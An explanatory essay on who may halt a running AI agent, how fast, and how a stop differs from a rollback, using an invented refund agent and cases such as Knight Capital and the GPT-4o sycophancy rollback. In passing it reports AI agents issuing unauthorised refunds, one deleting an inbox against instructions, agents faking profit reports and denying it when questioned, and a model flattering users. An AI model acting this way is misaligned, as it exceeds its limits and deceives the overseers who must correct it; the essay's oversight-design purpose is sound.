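# Emergency stop authority for deployed AI systems: who can halt a running system, how fast, and how this differs from a rollback

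## The person who can stop a running AI system

Emergency stop authority is the power of one person to halt a running AI system without prior approval. Some organisations give this power to a named individual, or to whoever is on duty in a named role, and set a time within which that person must act. For example, an online retailer might use an AI system to handle customer complaints. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order, judges whether the complaint is fair and, if so, issues a refund without an employee's approval.

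The retailer is invented, but the fault that would lead it to stop the system resembles a reported one. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, summarising a CNBC report, describes a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds in pursuit of good reviews. This account is second-hand, and the example relies on it only for the kind of fault.

### The people around the refund agent

The refund system is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers and payment services. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. This division matters for stopping an agent. Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only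 outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Similarly, the model in the refund system produces text asking for a refund, and the harness, which holds the password to the payment service, sends the instruction that moves the money.

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies the model. It could stop answering the retailer's requests, but it does not see the retailer's order book and cannot easily tell a generous refund from a wrong one. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. Here that is the retailer, which holds the account with the payment service and loses the money. Its on-call engineers answer technical alarms outside office hours and know how to shut the harness down. But suppose it is three in the morning and company rules require them to get a manager's agreement before they take a service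 away from customers.

The stop owner needs nobody's agreement. Say the retailer gives the role to the duty manager in its payments team. She may halt the refund agent on her own authority, and she has a way to do it, perhaps a control that disables the agent's access to the payment service. She also has a time limit, which turns the permission into a duty, because a manager who must act within minutes has to be reachable, have the control at hand and act without long consultation. The provider and the engineers each have some part of this permission, means and time limit, but neither has all three.

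Few banks could name the person who can stop their AI systems, according to Duffus and May (2026) in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*. Their employer, Wolters Kluwer, asked 230 US banking professionals where they felt least prepared, and about 72% chose either protocols for shutting a model off or reporting AI failures to regulators. The figure combines two answers, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so it is poor evidence of how many banks lack such a person. It still suggests that the role is far from routine, even in a closely supervised industry.

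### The vocabulary of a stop

An emergency stop halts a system, or a defined part of it, and leaves it in a safe state. The retailer might halt only refunds, for example, while the agent continues to tell customers where their parcels are. A rollback replaces the deployed version of a system with an earlier one, so service continues. A withdrawal, or recall, takes a product off the market or out of users' hands, usually through a legal process that takes days or weeks.

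A safe state is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm and people or other systems take over the work that depended on it. Halting a system does not guarantee a safe state. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off the cab's electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

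Switching off a refund agent has milder consequences, but customers with open complaints still need somebody to answer them, and some have a good claim to a refund. Duffus and May list ways a bank might carry on without a failed model: manual processing, fallback rules, a service with fewer functions or an alternative system. They add that if managers will not disable a failing system because the business would stop with it, the kill switch exists only on paper. The retailer's duty manager is in that position if no human team is ready to take over the complaints.

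The trigger is the evidence or signal on which the stop owner may or must act. For example, the retailer might allow the duty manager to stop the agent after a single worrying call from the warehouse, but require her to stop it once refunds pass a set ceiling, whatever she thinks the cause is.

Time to halt runs from the first harmful action to the last effect the system causes, so it includes detection, decision and execution. If the agent starts overpaying in the evening, and the duty manager hears of it before dawn and disables it within a minute, that minute is the smallest part of the time to halt.

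Restart authority is the power to put a halted system back into operation, and it need not belong to the stop owner. A retailer may want its duty manager to stop the agent on suspicion alone, but want someone else to investigate the cause before the agent makes any more payments.

### Perez's four questions

These terms describe a stop that somebody has already arranged. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, offers four questions for checking whether the arrangement is complete: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like the property of a device, while he sees it as an institutional practice that a device makes possible. He develops the questions using escalators, chemical plants and railways, then turns to AI, where he also applies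 them to forty governance instruments.

A stop can act at several points, which differ in how quickly it works and what damage it may do. The retailer can revoke the harness's credential for the payment service, which leaves the agent able to talk but not to pay. It can shut the harness down, but then customers lose the whole service. It can also ask the provider to cut off the model, which takes a call to another company. It should not rely on an instruction typed to the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent had lost the instruction, and she had to switch off her Mac to stop it, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW. Yue could reach the machine, but if the retailer's agent runs on rented servers,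 its staff cannot, so the company has to build a way to halt the agent beforehand.

Authority concerns who may stop what, under what conditions and over whose objection. Anyone present may press the stop button on an escalator, but control of the refund agent is divided among firms. The provider controls the model, the retailer the harness, and the payment service the movement of money. If the retailer bought the agent as part of a larger software package, control is divided further. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button. Duffus and May answer that it depends on the contract, since an owner inside the bank has no real authority over a vendor's system unless the contract grants it. An agent that hands out refunds for good reviews will also please whoever in the company is responsible for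 customer satisfaction, so the duty manager must be allowed to stop it even if that person objects.

A wrong refund is harder to notice than a rider caught in an escalator, which everyone nearby can see. It looks like a correct refund, since retailers do give money back out of goodwill. Perez describes a type of failure in which an assistant drifts from its task through a series of sensible-looking steps, so that no single step would justify a stop and only the total shows the problem. The refund agent could fail this way, and its customer ratings would rise as the fault grew, so a manager who watched only the ratings would see an improvement.

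The duty manager may not be able to rely on the agent's own records either. Perez cites a case study in which AI agents doing financial work, under threat of dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. He cautions that the scenarios in such experiments are stylised, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. As a modest precaution, the retailer should still base the duty manager's trigger on the payment service's ledger, which the agent cannot edit, rather than on the reasons the agent writes beside each refund.

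The last question is whose knowledge counts, meaning who can start, confirm or contest a stop based on what they know. It is easy to confuse with the question of authority. In the retailer's case, the customers see every wrong refund but have little reason to complain about one. The warehouse clerk may notice that the company is refunding goods that never came back. The provider may know that the model tends to please people who push. Perez argues that knowledge of the risk from agentic AI is scattered among developer, deployer and user, and that the law provides no way to combine their accounts.

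California adopted a partial remedy for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. It required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The retailer could easily do something similar by publishing the duty manager's number and telling the clerk that a hunch is reason enough to call. The clerk could then recommend a stop but would not have the authority to order one.

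### Why a button is not enough

Even if the retailer's control cuts the agent off from the payment service at once in testing, it can still fail on the night it is needed.

A stop control fails if nobody present is authorized to use it. An on-call engineer, for example, might have the access to stop a system but not the permission. Perez, who found no stop of any kind in about four-fifths of the AI incidents he studied, gives a more extreme hypothetical: an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the house is a child with no account on the system. For physical equipment, he proposes a marked manual control that anyone can operate without credentials.

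Open permission also has a weakness, as his account of a real accident shows. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to and the danger was plain to see. He died ten days later. The riders may have felt no duty to act because everyone had the same power, which would favour naming a stop owner. But reminders may also help. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot settle the question, but they suggest that people who hold a stopping power need reminding of it, whether or not they are named as stop owners.

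A control also fails if nobody recognises the reason to use it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate, which they assumed was mostly water. The pressure actually came from methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and the release killed four workers. AI controls have the same problem. CrowdStrike, a US security company, now offers a tool that terminates a misbehaving agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga replied that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". Parnes has a competing business to promote, but the La Porte accident supports his point.

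Even a prompt and justified stop can leave the activity running elsewhere. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that if an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel it. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The article also reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published in August 2026, that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

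Homeland Security News Wire proposes testing this with a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drill on agents working together as well as singly. During such a drill, the retailer would check the payment service's ledger. If refunds are still leaving the account after the duty manager has used her control, the emergency stop is not yet complete, whatever the agent's status page shows.

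## Stopping a system compared with rolling back a deployment

Suppose the retailer installed a new version of its refund agent on Monday, and the overpayments began that night. An engineer might suggest rolling back to last week's version. That could well fix the fault, but the duty manager would still need to stop the agent, because it would keep paying refunds while the engineers arranged the change.

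### The two procedures, step by step

A rollback starts when the engineer who notices the bad refunds reports them and asks for an earlier version. Somebody then has to choose one, which can be difficult because an agent has several parts that change separately: the model, the harness, its settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every task). If the retailer changed the prompt on Monday and the harness on Tuesday, restoring only one of them could produce a combination that nobody has tested.

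Someone, usually whoever is responsible for the service, must then approve the rollback, since the earlier version may lack features that customers or other software now rely on. The engineers then release the earlier version in stages. They might send it a twentieth of the complaints at first and check its refunds before sending it more. The stages protect customers from a bad replacement, but they also leave the faulty version handling the remaining complaints until the release is complete.

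An emergency stop starts with a trigger, such as a breach of the refund ceiling. The duty manager decides alone and does not need to know whether the model, the prompt or the harness is at fault. She disables the agent's access to the payment service, checks the ledger to confirm that refunds have stopped, and passes the open complaints to a human team, which works more slowly. The agent then stays off until somebody with restart authority restarts it. The stop does not fix the agent's fault or correct the wrong refunds customers have already received.

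| | Emergency stop | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | End harm that is under way | Restore a service that used to work |
| Who decides | The stop owner, alone | Whoever approves releases, usually at an engineer's request |
| What they must know first | That the system may be causing harm | That a recent change caused the fault, and that an earlier version lacks it |
| Typical duration (rough) | Seconds or minutes after the decision, if the control already exists | Minutes for a single setting, a day or more for a large service |
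| What happens to service | It ends, wholly or in part, and people or another system take over | It continues, partly on the faulty version until the change is complete |
| What it leaves undone | The fault, the lost service and the harm already done | The harm already done, and any fault outside the restored version |

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, also lists shutting down a system and returning it to an earlier version as separate measures.

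A rollback requires knowledge that can take engineers a long time to get. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which classified incidents at Microsoft, found that one symptom could have many causes. Unexpected model output, for example, could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

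OpenAI had an easier diagnosis to make in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI monitored its use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

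Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On 29 April chief executive Sam Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Some people therefore had the flattering version for about five days.

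A rollback suited this case because the trouble followed a single update with a known date, and the previous version was still available. A full stop would also have been very disruptive, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The harm OpenAI described came from conversation, so there was no stream of payments or deletions to cut off. This is a weaker reason for not stopping the system, because OpenAI also raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and Tuesday's rollback could not help someone who had acted on bad advice on Saturday.

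OpenAI could not have relied on its tests to decide which version to keep. The update had generally done well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The main reason to prefer the earlier version was that the public had already used it without similar complaints.

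The rollback also did not fix the training method behind the flattery. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it was still testing further fixes when it published its first account. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. His comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as a stopgap. But if the prompt had been the cause, restoring the old model under the new prompt would have left the flattery in place.

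### When an earlier version does not help

A rollback can only reverse a change, and many faults have other causes. In the Microsoft study, rollbacks resolved 15.2% of incidents, and some of those restored old settings rather than old software. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the incidents, and customers' mistakes caused another 14.1%. Faulty processors, for example, could make a model produce gibberish, and an older model on the same processors would presumably do so too. These figures are only a rough guide to harmful AI behaviour because they come from one company, and most of the incidents were slow or failed services, while only 14.5% involved invalid output.

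The retailer could easily have a fault that a rollback would not fix. If the agent's credential lets it pay refunds of any size, last week's version can too. If the returns database marks missing parcels as received, last week's version will also treat them as received. If the payment service has started processing every request twice, no version of the agent will pay the right amount.

The earlier version may also have the same weakness, unnoticed. A model that gives in to pushy customers may have had that flaw for months before enough customers learned to push for anyone to notice. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, includes the option of withdrawing one or more previous versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. In one of its imagined cases, attackers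 use a rival's leaked model to get past a company's safety filters faster than the company can repair them. The company's own model has been on sale for six months. Because the change is in what the attackers can do, the company has no recent update to reverse, and it withdraws the model from everyone.

Sometimes there is no good earlier version to restore. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as shutdowns. Both products were so new that they hardly had an established version to roll back to.

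### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, spread a fault in its automated order router by removing new code during an emergency. The router was not AI, but engineers could make the same mistake with an AI system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the details. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

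Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the installation.

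Power Peg also had a defect. It originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when a customer's order was filled, but Knight moved this count to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades (roughly 90,000 a minute) in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

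Senior staff saw unusual holdings building up as soon as the market opened. The firm left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router went on trading. The new code was a natural guess because it had just gone into service, and in one attempt at a fix they uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working. But those servers still had Power Peg on them, and without the new code the flag started it there too, so the rollback extended the fault from one server to all eight.

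Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing a clue to the real cause, an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, as long as they recognized that it was sending orders it should not send. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

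By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC's order gives no separate figure for the losses caused by the rollback. A halt in the first few minutes would have left Knight with far smaller positions, but the firm would still have had to close them. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

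### Actions that the agent has already taken

The word "rollback" is confusing here because engineers also use it for undoing what an agent has done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, meaning the information it has gathered during a task, from the state of the outside world. Engineers can always cut the agent's state back to an earlier point, but they can restore the outside world only in part.

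*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the world exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. A retailer's mistaken refund meets the first condition because the ledger shows the payment. It is likely to fail the other two, since the retailer may need the customer or a bank to return the money, and the customer may have spent it.

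The retailer can still compensate for the error, perhaps by asking for repayment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers pair each action that affects an outside system with another that reverses it. The paper acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Reversal is also harder when several agents act at once, because undoing one agent's work may disturb another's.

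Actions of this kind may be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use, and 203 of them did more than read information. They put 115 of the 203 in their most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI help, and agreed with only 75, though most of his changes made the rating more severe.

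Careless restoration can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased legitimate work that someone else had done since. If the retailer restored last night's copy of its order database to remove the agent's entries, it would lose this morning's real orders too.

Restoring the agent's own state has a similar danger. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that a restarted agent may repeat actions it has already taken. A refund agent restored to yesterday's memory could treat a complaint settled today as still open and issue the refund again. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any rollback mechanism, so the retailer should not assume that its agent software will prevent this.

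### When a stop does more harm

A stop takes the service away from everyone, including the people for whom it was working. If someone stops the refund agent at three in the morning, most customers wait a few extra hours. A stop would be much harder to justify if an ambulance service used an AI system to sort emergency calls and the system began ranking some minor injuries in the wrong order. Without a trained team ready to take over, a stop would also delay help for patients with heart attacks. The ambulance service would do better to switch back to last month's version, if that version was known to work and ready to run.

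O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could kill people or do serious economic damage. They add that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because few people had yet built anything on them. Stopping quickly can also be dangerous. Perez notes that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant may cause the release it was meant to prevent, which is why trained operators shut a plant down in a set order.

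The decision depends on how much harm the faulty system will do during a rollback and how much people will suffer while the service is off. Both estimates are uncertain, and a company has reasons to exaggerate the second. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that shuts down a model may lose money, reputation and customers to its competitors. A company's claims that users cannot do without its service therefore deserve some suspicion.

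### Measures between running and stopping

A developer can often restrict a system without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list four kinds of restriction, all of which assume that the developer still controls access to the model. The developer can block particular users or allow only approved ones. It can throttle the system by limiting how many requests it handles in a given time. It can remove a capability, such as browsing the web or acting without approval. It can also forbid certain uses, especially ones where a mistake would be dangerous.

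When one customer's requests overloaded a service, Microsoft's engineers temporarily limited that customer's request rate. They blocked a malicious user who had got around a limit on image requests, then enforced the limit. Adding or disabling features resolved 7.6% of the incidents in the study, the same share as code fixes.

Throttling slows the harm without ending it. If the retailer cut its agent from 200 refunds an hour to ten, it would lose less money while it investigated, but some of the ten might still be wrong. Throttling every customer also slows down those whom a delay would harm most. O'Brien and colleagues imagine another case in which a company limits requests from all customers except those, such as emergency services, that it has approved in advance because safety depends on them.

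Disabling one capability can end the harm if that capability is the one causing it. The retailer might let the agent recommend refunds but require an employee to pay them. Customers would wait a little longer, but the agent could no longer lose the company's money by itself.

Switching to a backup, such as a human team or a simple program with fixed rules, keeps the service running. Unlike an earlier version of the agent, a backup doesn't have to use the same model, so it can avoid a fault that every version shares. But a backup that reads the same faulty returns database will make the same mistakes.

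A company has to build these narrower controls before it needs them. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### Which measure comes first

Operators can handle most cases by stopping or restricting the system first, then finding the cause, and only then choosing between a rollback, a repair and retirement. Microsoft's engineers often began like this. In 22.4% of the incidents, they improvised a way to relieve the symptom, sometimes without understanding the cause.

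The stop owner should first apply the narrowest restriction that she is confident will end the harm. If she cannot tell which restriction that is, she should stop the whole system, unless people depend on it and no backup is ready. In that case, she should restrict whatever she can and bring in a backup or a trusted earlier version as fast as possible.

After the system is stopped, the engineers can look for the cause without running up further costs. A rollback is the right choice if a recent change caused the fault and an earlier version is free of it. If the fault is in permissions, data or an outside tool, or is present in every version, the company has to repair it. If a repair is impossible or would cost more than the system is worth, the company should retire the system.

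In the retailer's case, the duty manager might disable payments at 3 a.m. and leave the engineers to investigate in the morning. The engineers might find that the returns database had been marking missing parcels as received since Monday, the day of the new release. The timing would have made the release look like the cause, but rolling it back during the night would not have fixed the problem. The engineers would correct the database and keep the new version.

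## Naming the owner and defining the authority to stop

The duty manager can switch off refunds at three in the morning only if the retailer has already given her the authority to do so. A company records that decision in a designation, a short document that names the stop owner and sets out what that person may halt, so staff can look up who is in charge during an incident. The law gives companies little guidance on writing one. The EU AI Act, for example, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human overseers, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

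### What the designation contains

A designation has to define what the system includes. "The refund agent" could mean the model, the harness, the credential for the payment service or the queue of refunds the agent has requested but the payment service has not yet paid. If the document leaves out the queue, someone in finance may object when the duty manager freezes it, and the argument will take time.

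The system also needs a named stop owner for every hour it runs. People go on holiday and change jobs, so it is usually safer to assign the authority to a role with a rota, provided the rota lists one person at any moment. Duffus and May warn that when a committee shares the responsibility and no individual can act, the decision tends to stall just when speed matters most. If the stop owner does not answer within a set time, a deputy should take over automatically so that an engineer who cannot reach the owner is not left waiting for permission.

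The stop owner needs to know what she may halt without approval, and whether anyone may overrule her. She should inform other people after the stop, because a senior manager who hears about it beforehand can object, which turns the notice into a request for approval. Some of the people she informs will have work to do, such as taking over the complaints or, in a bank, explaining the failure to the regulator.

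The company has to promise not to punish anyone who stops the system because they honestly believe it might be causing harm. The duty manager acts on partial evidence, so some of her stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If the company disciplines her for one of them, the next duty manager will wait for proof before stopping the system.

Naming an owner who lacks the power to stop the system can be worse than naming no one. Perez notes that legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without controlling it. A duty manager who has the title but no working login to the payment service would be in that position.

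For the refund agent, the designation might read as follows:

> This designation covers the refund agent's AI model, the harness that runs it, its credential for the payment service, and any refunds it has requested that have not yet left the company's account. It does not cover refunds that employees issue themselves. The stop owner is the duty manager named on the payments rota, which runs day and night, including holidays. If she does not answer within five minutes, the on-call engineer becomes the stop owner until she does. The stop owner may halt refunds or shut down the whole agent without approval whenever she suspects that it is causing harm, and nobody may order her to keep it running. She may not change the agent's settings or restart it. Only the head of payment risk may order a restart. Any employee or contractor may call the stop owner to recommend a stop, and she records each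 call and her decision. Within 15 minutes of a stop, she informs the on-call engineer and the customer service team, which takes over the open complaints. She informs the head of finance by nine the next morning. The company will not discipline or disadvantage anyone for stopping the agent, or for recommending a stop, in good faith, even if the agent turns out to have been working properly.

### One named person or anyone present

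The retailer could instead let any employee stop the agent. US rules for offshore oil and gas work give everyone the power to stop work and one person the final say. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, an operator's safety and environmental management programme (SEMS) must include both "stop work authority" and "ultimate work authority".

Section 250.1930, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, requires operators to give all personnel stop work authority (SWA). Personnel may stop work or decline a task, "without fear of reprisal", when an imminent danger could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. This right is broader than that of American workers in general, who, as Perez explains, may refuse only work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them.

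Under section 250.1931, one person holds ultimate work authority. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in its note on the draft rule, *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements*, that operators would have to identify who has ultimate authority over safety and decisions at a facility. Stopping work does not require that person's approval. Under section 250.1930, as reproduced by FindLaw, work may resume once this person determines that the danger is absent or over, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Operators must also teach the stop procedures to new personnel and review them at every safety meeting.

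Workers who have a legal right to stop work may not use it. A junior contractor may hesitate to halt a job that his supervisor wants finished, even if the rule forbids reprisals. The closest evidence on whether workers use the right comes from other settings and is mixed.

The escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026 is a clear case of bystanders not using a stop control that was available to all of them. The Albany Advertiser reported that surveillance video showed more than a dozen commuters walking past the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, without helping. Perez, drawing on the *Boston Globe*, says instead that two riders tugged at him for a moment and then left. About twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m.

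Indifference may not be the whole explanation. Perez cites research on CCTV footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A street fight is different from an escalator accident, but the finding suggests that people are often willing to help. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey tried to help but did not use the control that would have stopped the escalator.

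In the July accident on the same escalator, a rider did press the button, and Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) quotes the transit authority's reminder that any member of the public may press it. That rider was directly ahead of the trapped woman, according to WHDH (2026), whereas the people who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase. The rider's closeness may explain the quick response as well as the authority's safety campaign does, because someone so near could hardly assume that another person would act.

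Naming one person removes that assumption, but a named person can also fail to act. Airline pilots have the training and controls to abandon a landing, and they must do so if their approach is unstable. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report in which they did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. An AI stop owner probably needs something similar, such as an alarm that keeps calling her until she records a decision.

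Letting anyone stop a system works best when the danger is visible and stopping causes little disruption. A warehouse robot that is crushing a shelf meets both conditions, so anyone nearby should be able to halt it. The refund agent's mistakes are hard to see, and if anyone could stop it, everyone would probably assume that somebody else was watching the ledger. The retailer therefore needs to make one person responsible for checking the ledger and give everyone else a way to reach her.

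### Choosing the stop owner

The business manager who runs customer service can recognize a wrong refund and knows how a stop would affect customers. But she may also have a customer satisfaction target that the faulty agent is helping her meet. An engineer has no such target and knows the controls best, but engineers tend to look for the cause first, as Knight Capital's did while its router kept trading. The retailer chose a duty manager in the payments team, who avoids both problems because her job is to protect the money. She needs training, though, because she must be able to use the control at night without an engineer's help.

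Some companies might prefer to require two people to agree before a system stops. This protects against a rash or malicious stop, but it also makes a stop less likely to happen. Suppose two managers each answer the phone 90% of the time, independently. If either can stop the agent alone, the company can reach someone with the authority to stop it 99% of the time. If both must agree, the company can reach them both only 81% of the time, and discussing the decision adds further delay.

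Requiring two people to authorize a stop makes more sense where stopping is itself dangerous, as in a chemical plant. A company can also let one person make a narrow stop but require a second person to approve a complete shutdown.

Companies can create a two-key system by accident. Perez notes that different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt, so no single party can impose one. At the retailer, the duty manager might be able to disable the agent's credential while an engineer's automated script issues a new one every hour. Her stop would then last an hour at most unless the engineer also acted.

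Whether the provider or the deployer holds the authority to stop influences how many people a stop affects. A provider that switches off a model takes it away from every customer, including those with no problem, so it will want strong evidence. The deployer can stop its own use on weaker evidence and usually sees the harm first. But Perez observes that AI deployers depend on the provider more than earlier deployers depended on manufacturers. An airline has engineers who understand the aircraft it didn't build, while a company that rents a model cannot inspect it.

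The deployer should therefore have a stop owner for everything it controls, and a contract that covers the rest. Duffus and May recommend terms that require the vendor to report incidents promptly, pass on complaints that suggest an AI fault and announce changes to the model. They warn that older software contracts typically give the customer no power to stop the system. The retailer should also ask for a named contact at the provider who can cut off the model at night, with a promised response time.

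Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute for such a contract. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers volunteered to work together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. He proposes that everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop a system should agree to a binding plan before it goes into service.

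### Why restarting needs more permission

Companies usually make permission to stop a system easier to get than permission to restart it, because stopping it unnecessarily costs less than letting it run with a fault. Suppose an unnecessary stop would cost the retailer $2,000 in overtime and delays, while a real fault left running until morning would cost $50,000. Stopping is then cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above 4%, since 4% of $50,000 is $2,000. The duty manager should therefore stop the agent whenever the chance is above that threshold, even though most of her stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

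Once the agent is off, it can make no new payments. If each further hour without it costs $200, a ten-hour investigation costs the same $2,000, which is worthwhile if the investigation removes a 4% chance of restarting a faulty agent. The person who orders the restart can therefore insist on evidence that the duty manager had no time to collect.

It also helps to give the power to stop the agent and the power to restart it to different people. A duty manager who could restart the agent would face pressure to do so from every colleague whose work had piled up. If she can't, they have to take their complaints to someone who is rested and able to ask the engineers what went wrong.

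The argument depends on a stop doing little harm. If stopping the system would delay ambulances, an unnecessary stop could do as much harm as the fault. The person in charge would then need better evidence before stopping, and the service would need a faster way to resume.

### Mistaken and malicious stops

A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy to misuse. Perez cites figures from Greater Anglia, a British train operator, which recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes each. A competitor, an extortionist or an angry employee might likewise stop a company's AI system to disrupt its business.

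Making a stop control harder to find is a bad way to prevent misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. It is better to penalise misuse, as London does under its railway byelaws by fining people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

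The company can penalize someone for stopping the system only if it knows who did it. Perez points out that when anyone may press an escalator button, it can be impossible to trace who was responsible. An AI stop control can record each user, as long as staff do not share a password. The retailer should review every stop and punish only dishonest ones. If several honest stops prove unnecessary, the trigger is probably too sensitive, and the company should adjust it rather than blame the duty manager.

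Engineers can also make a mistaken stop less harmful. Escalators have a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts, so that riders do not pitch forward. On modern British trains, an alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes, but one pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can get off safely. The retailer could likewise hold the agent's refunds in a queue instead of cancelling them. If the duty manager was wrong to stop the agent, honest customers would only get their money a few hours late.

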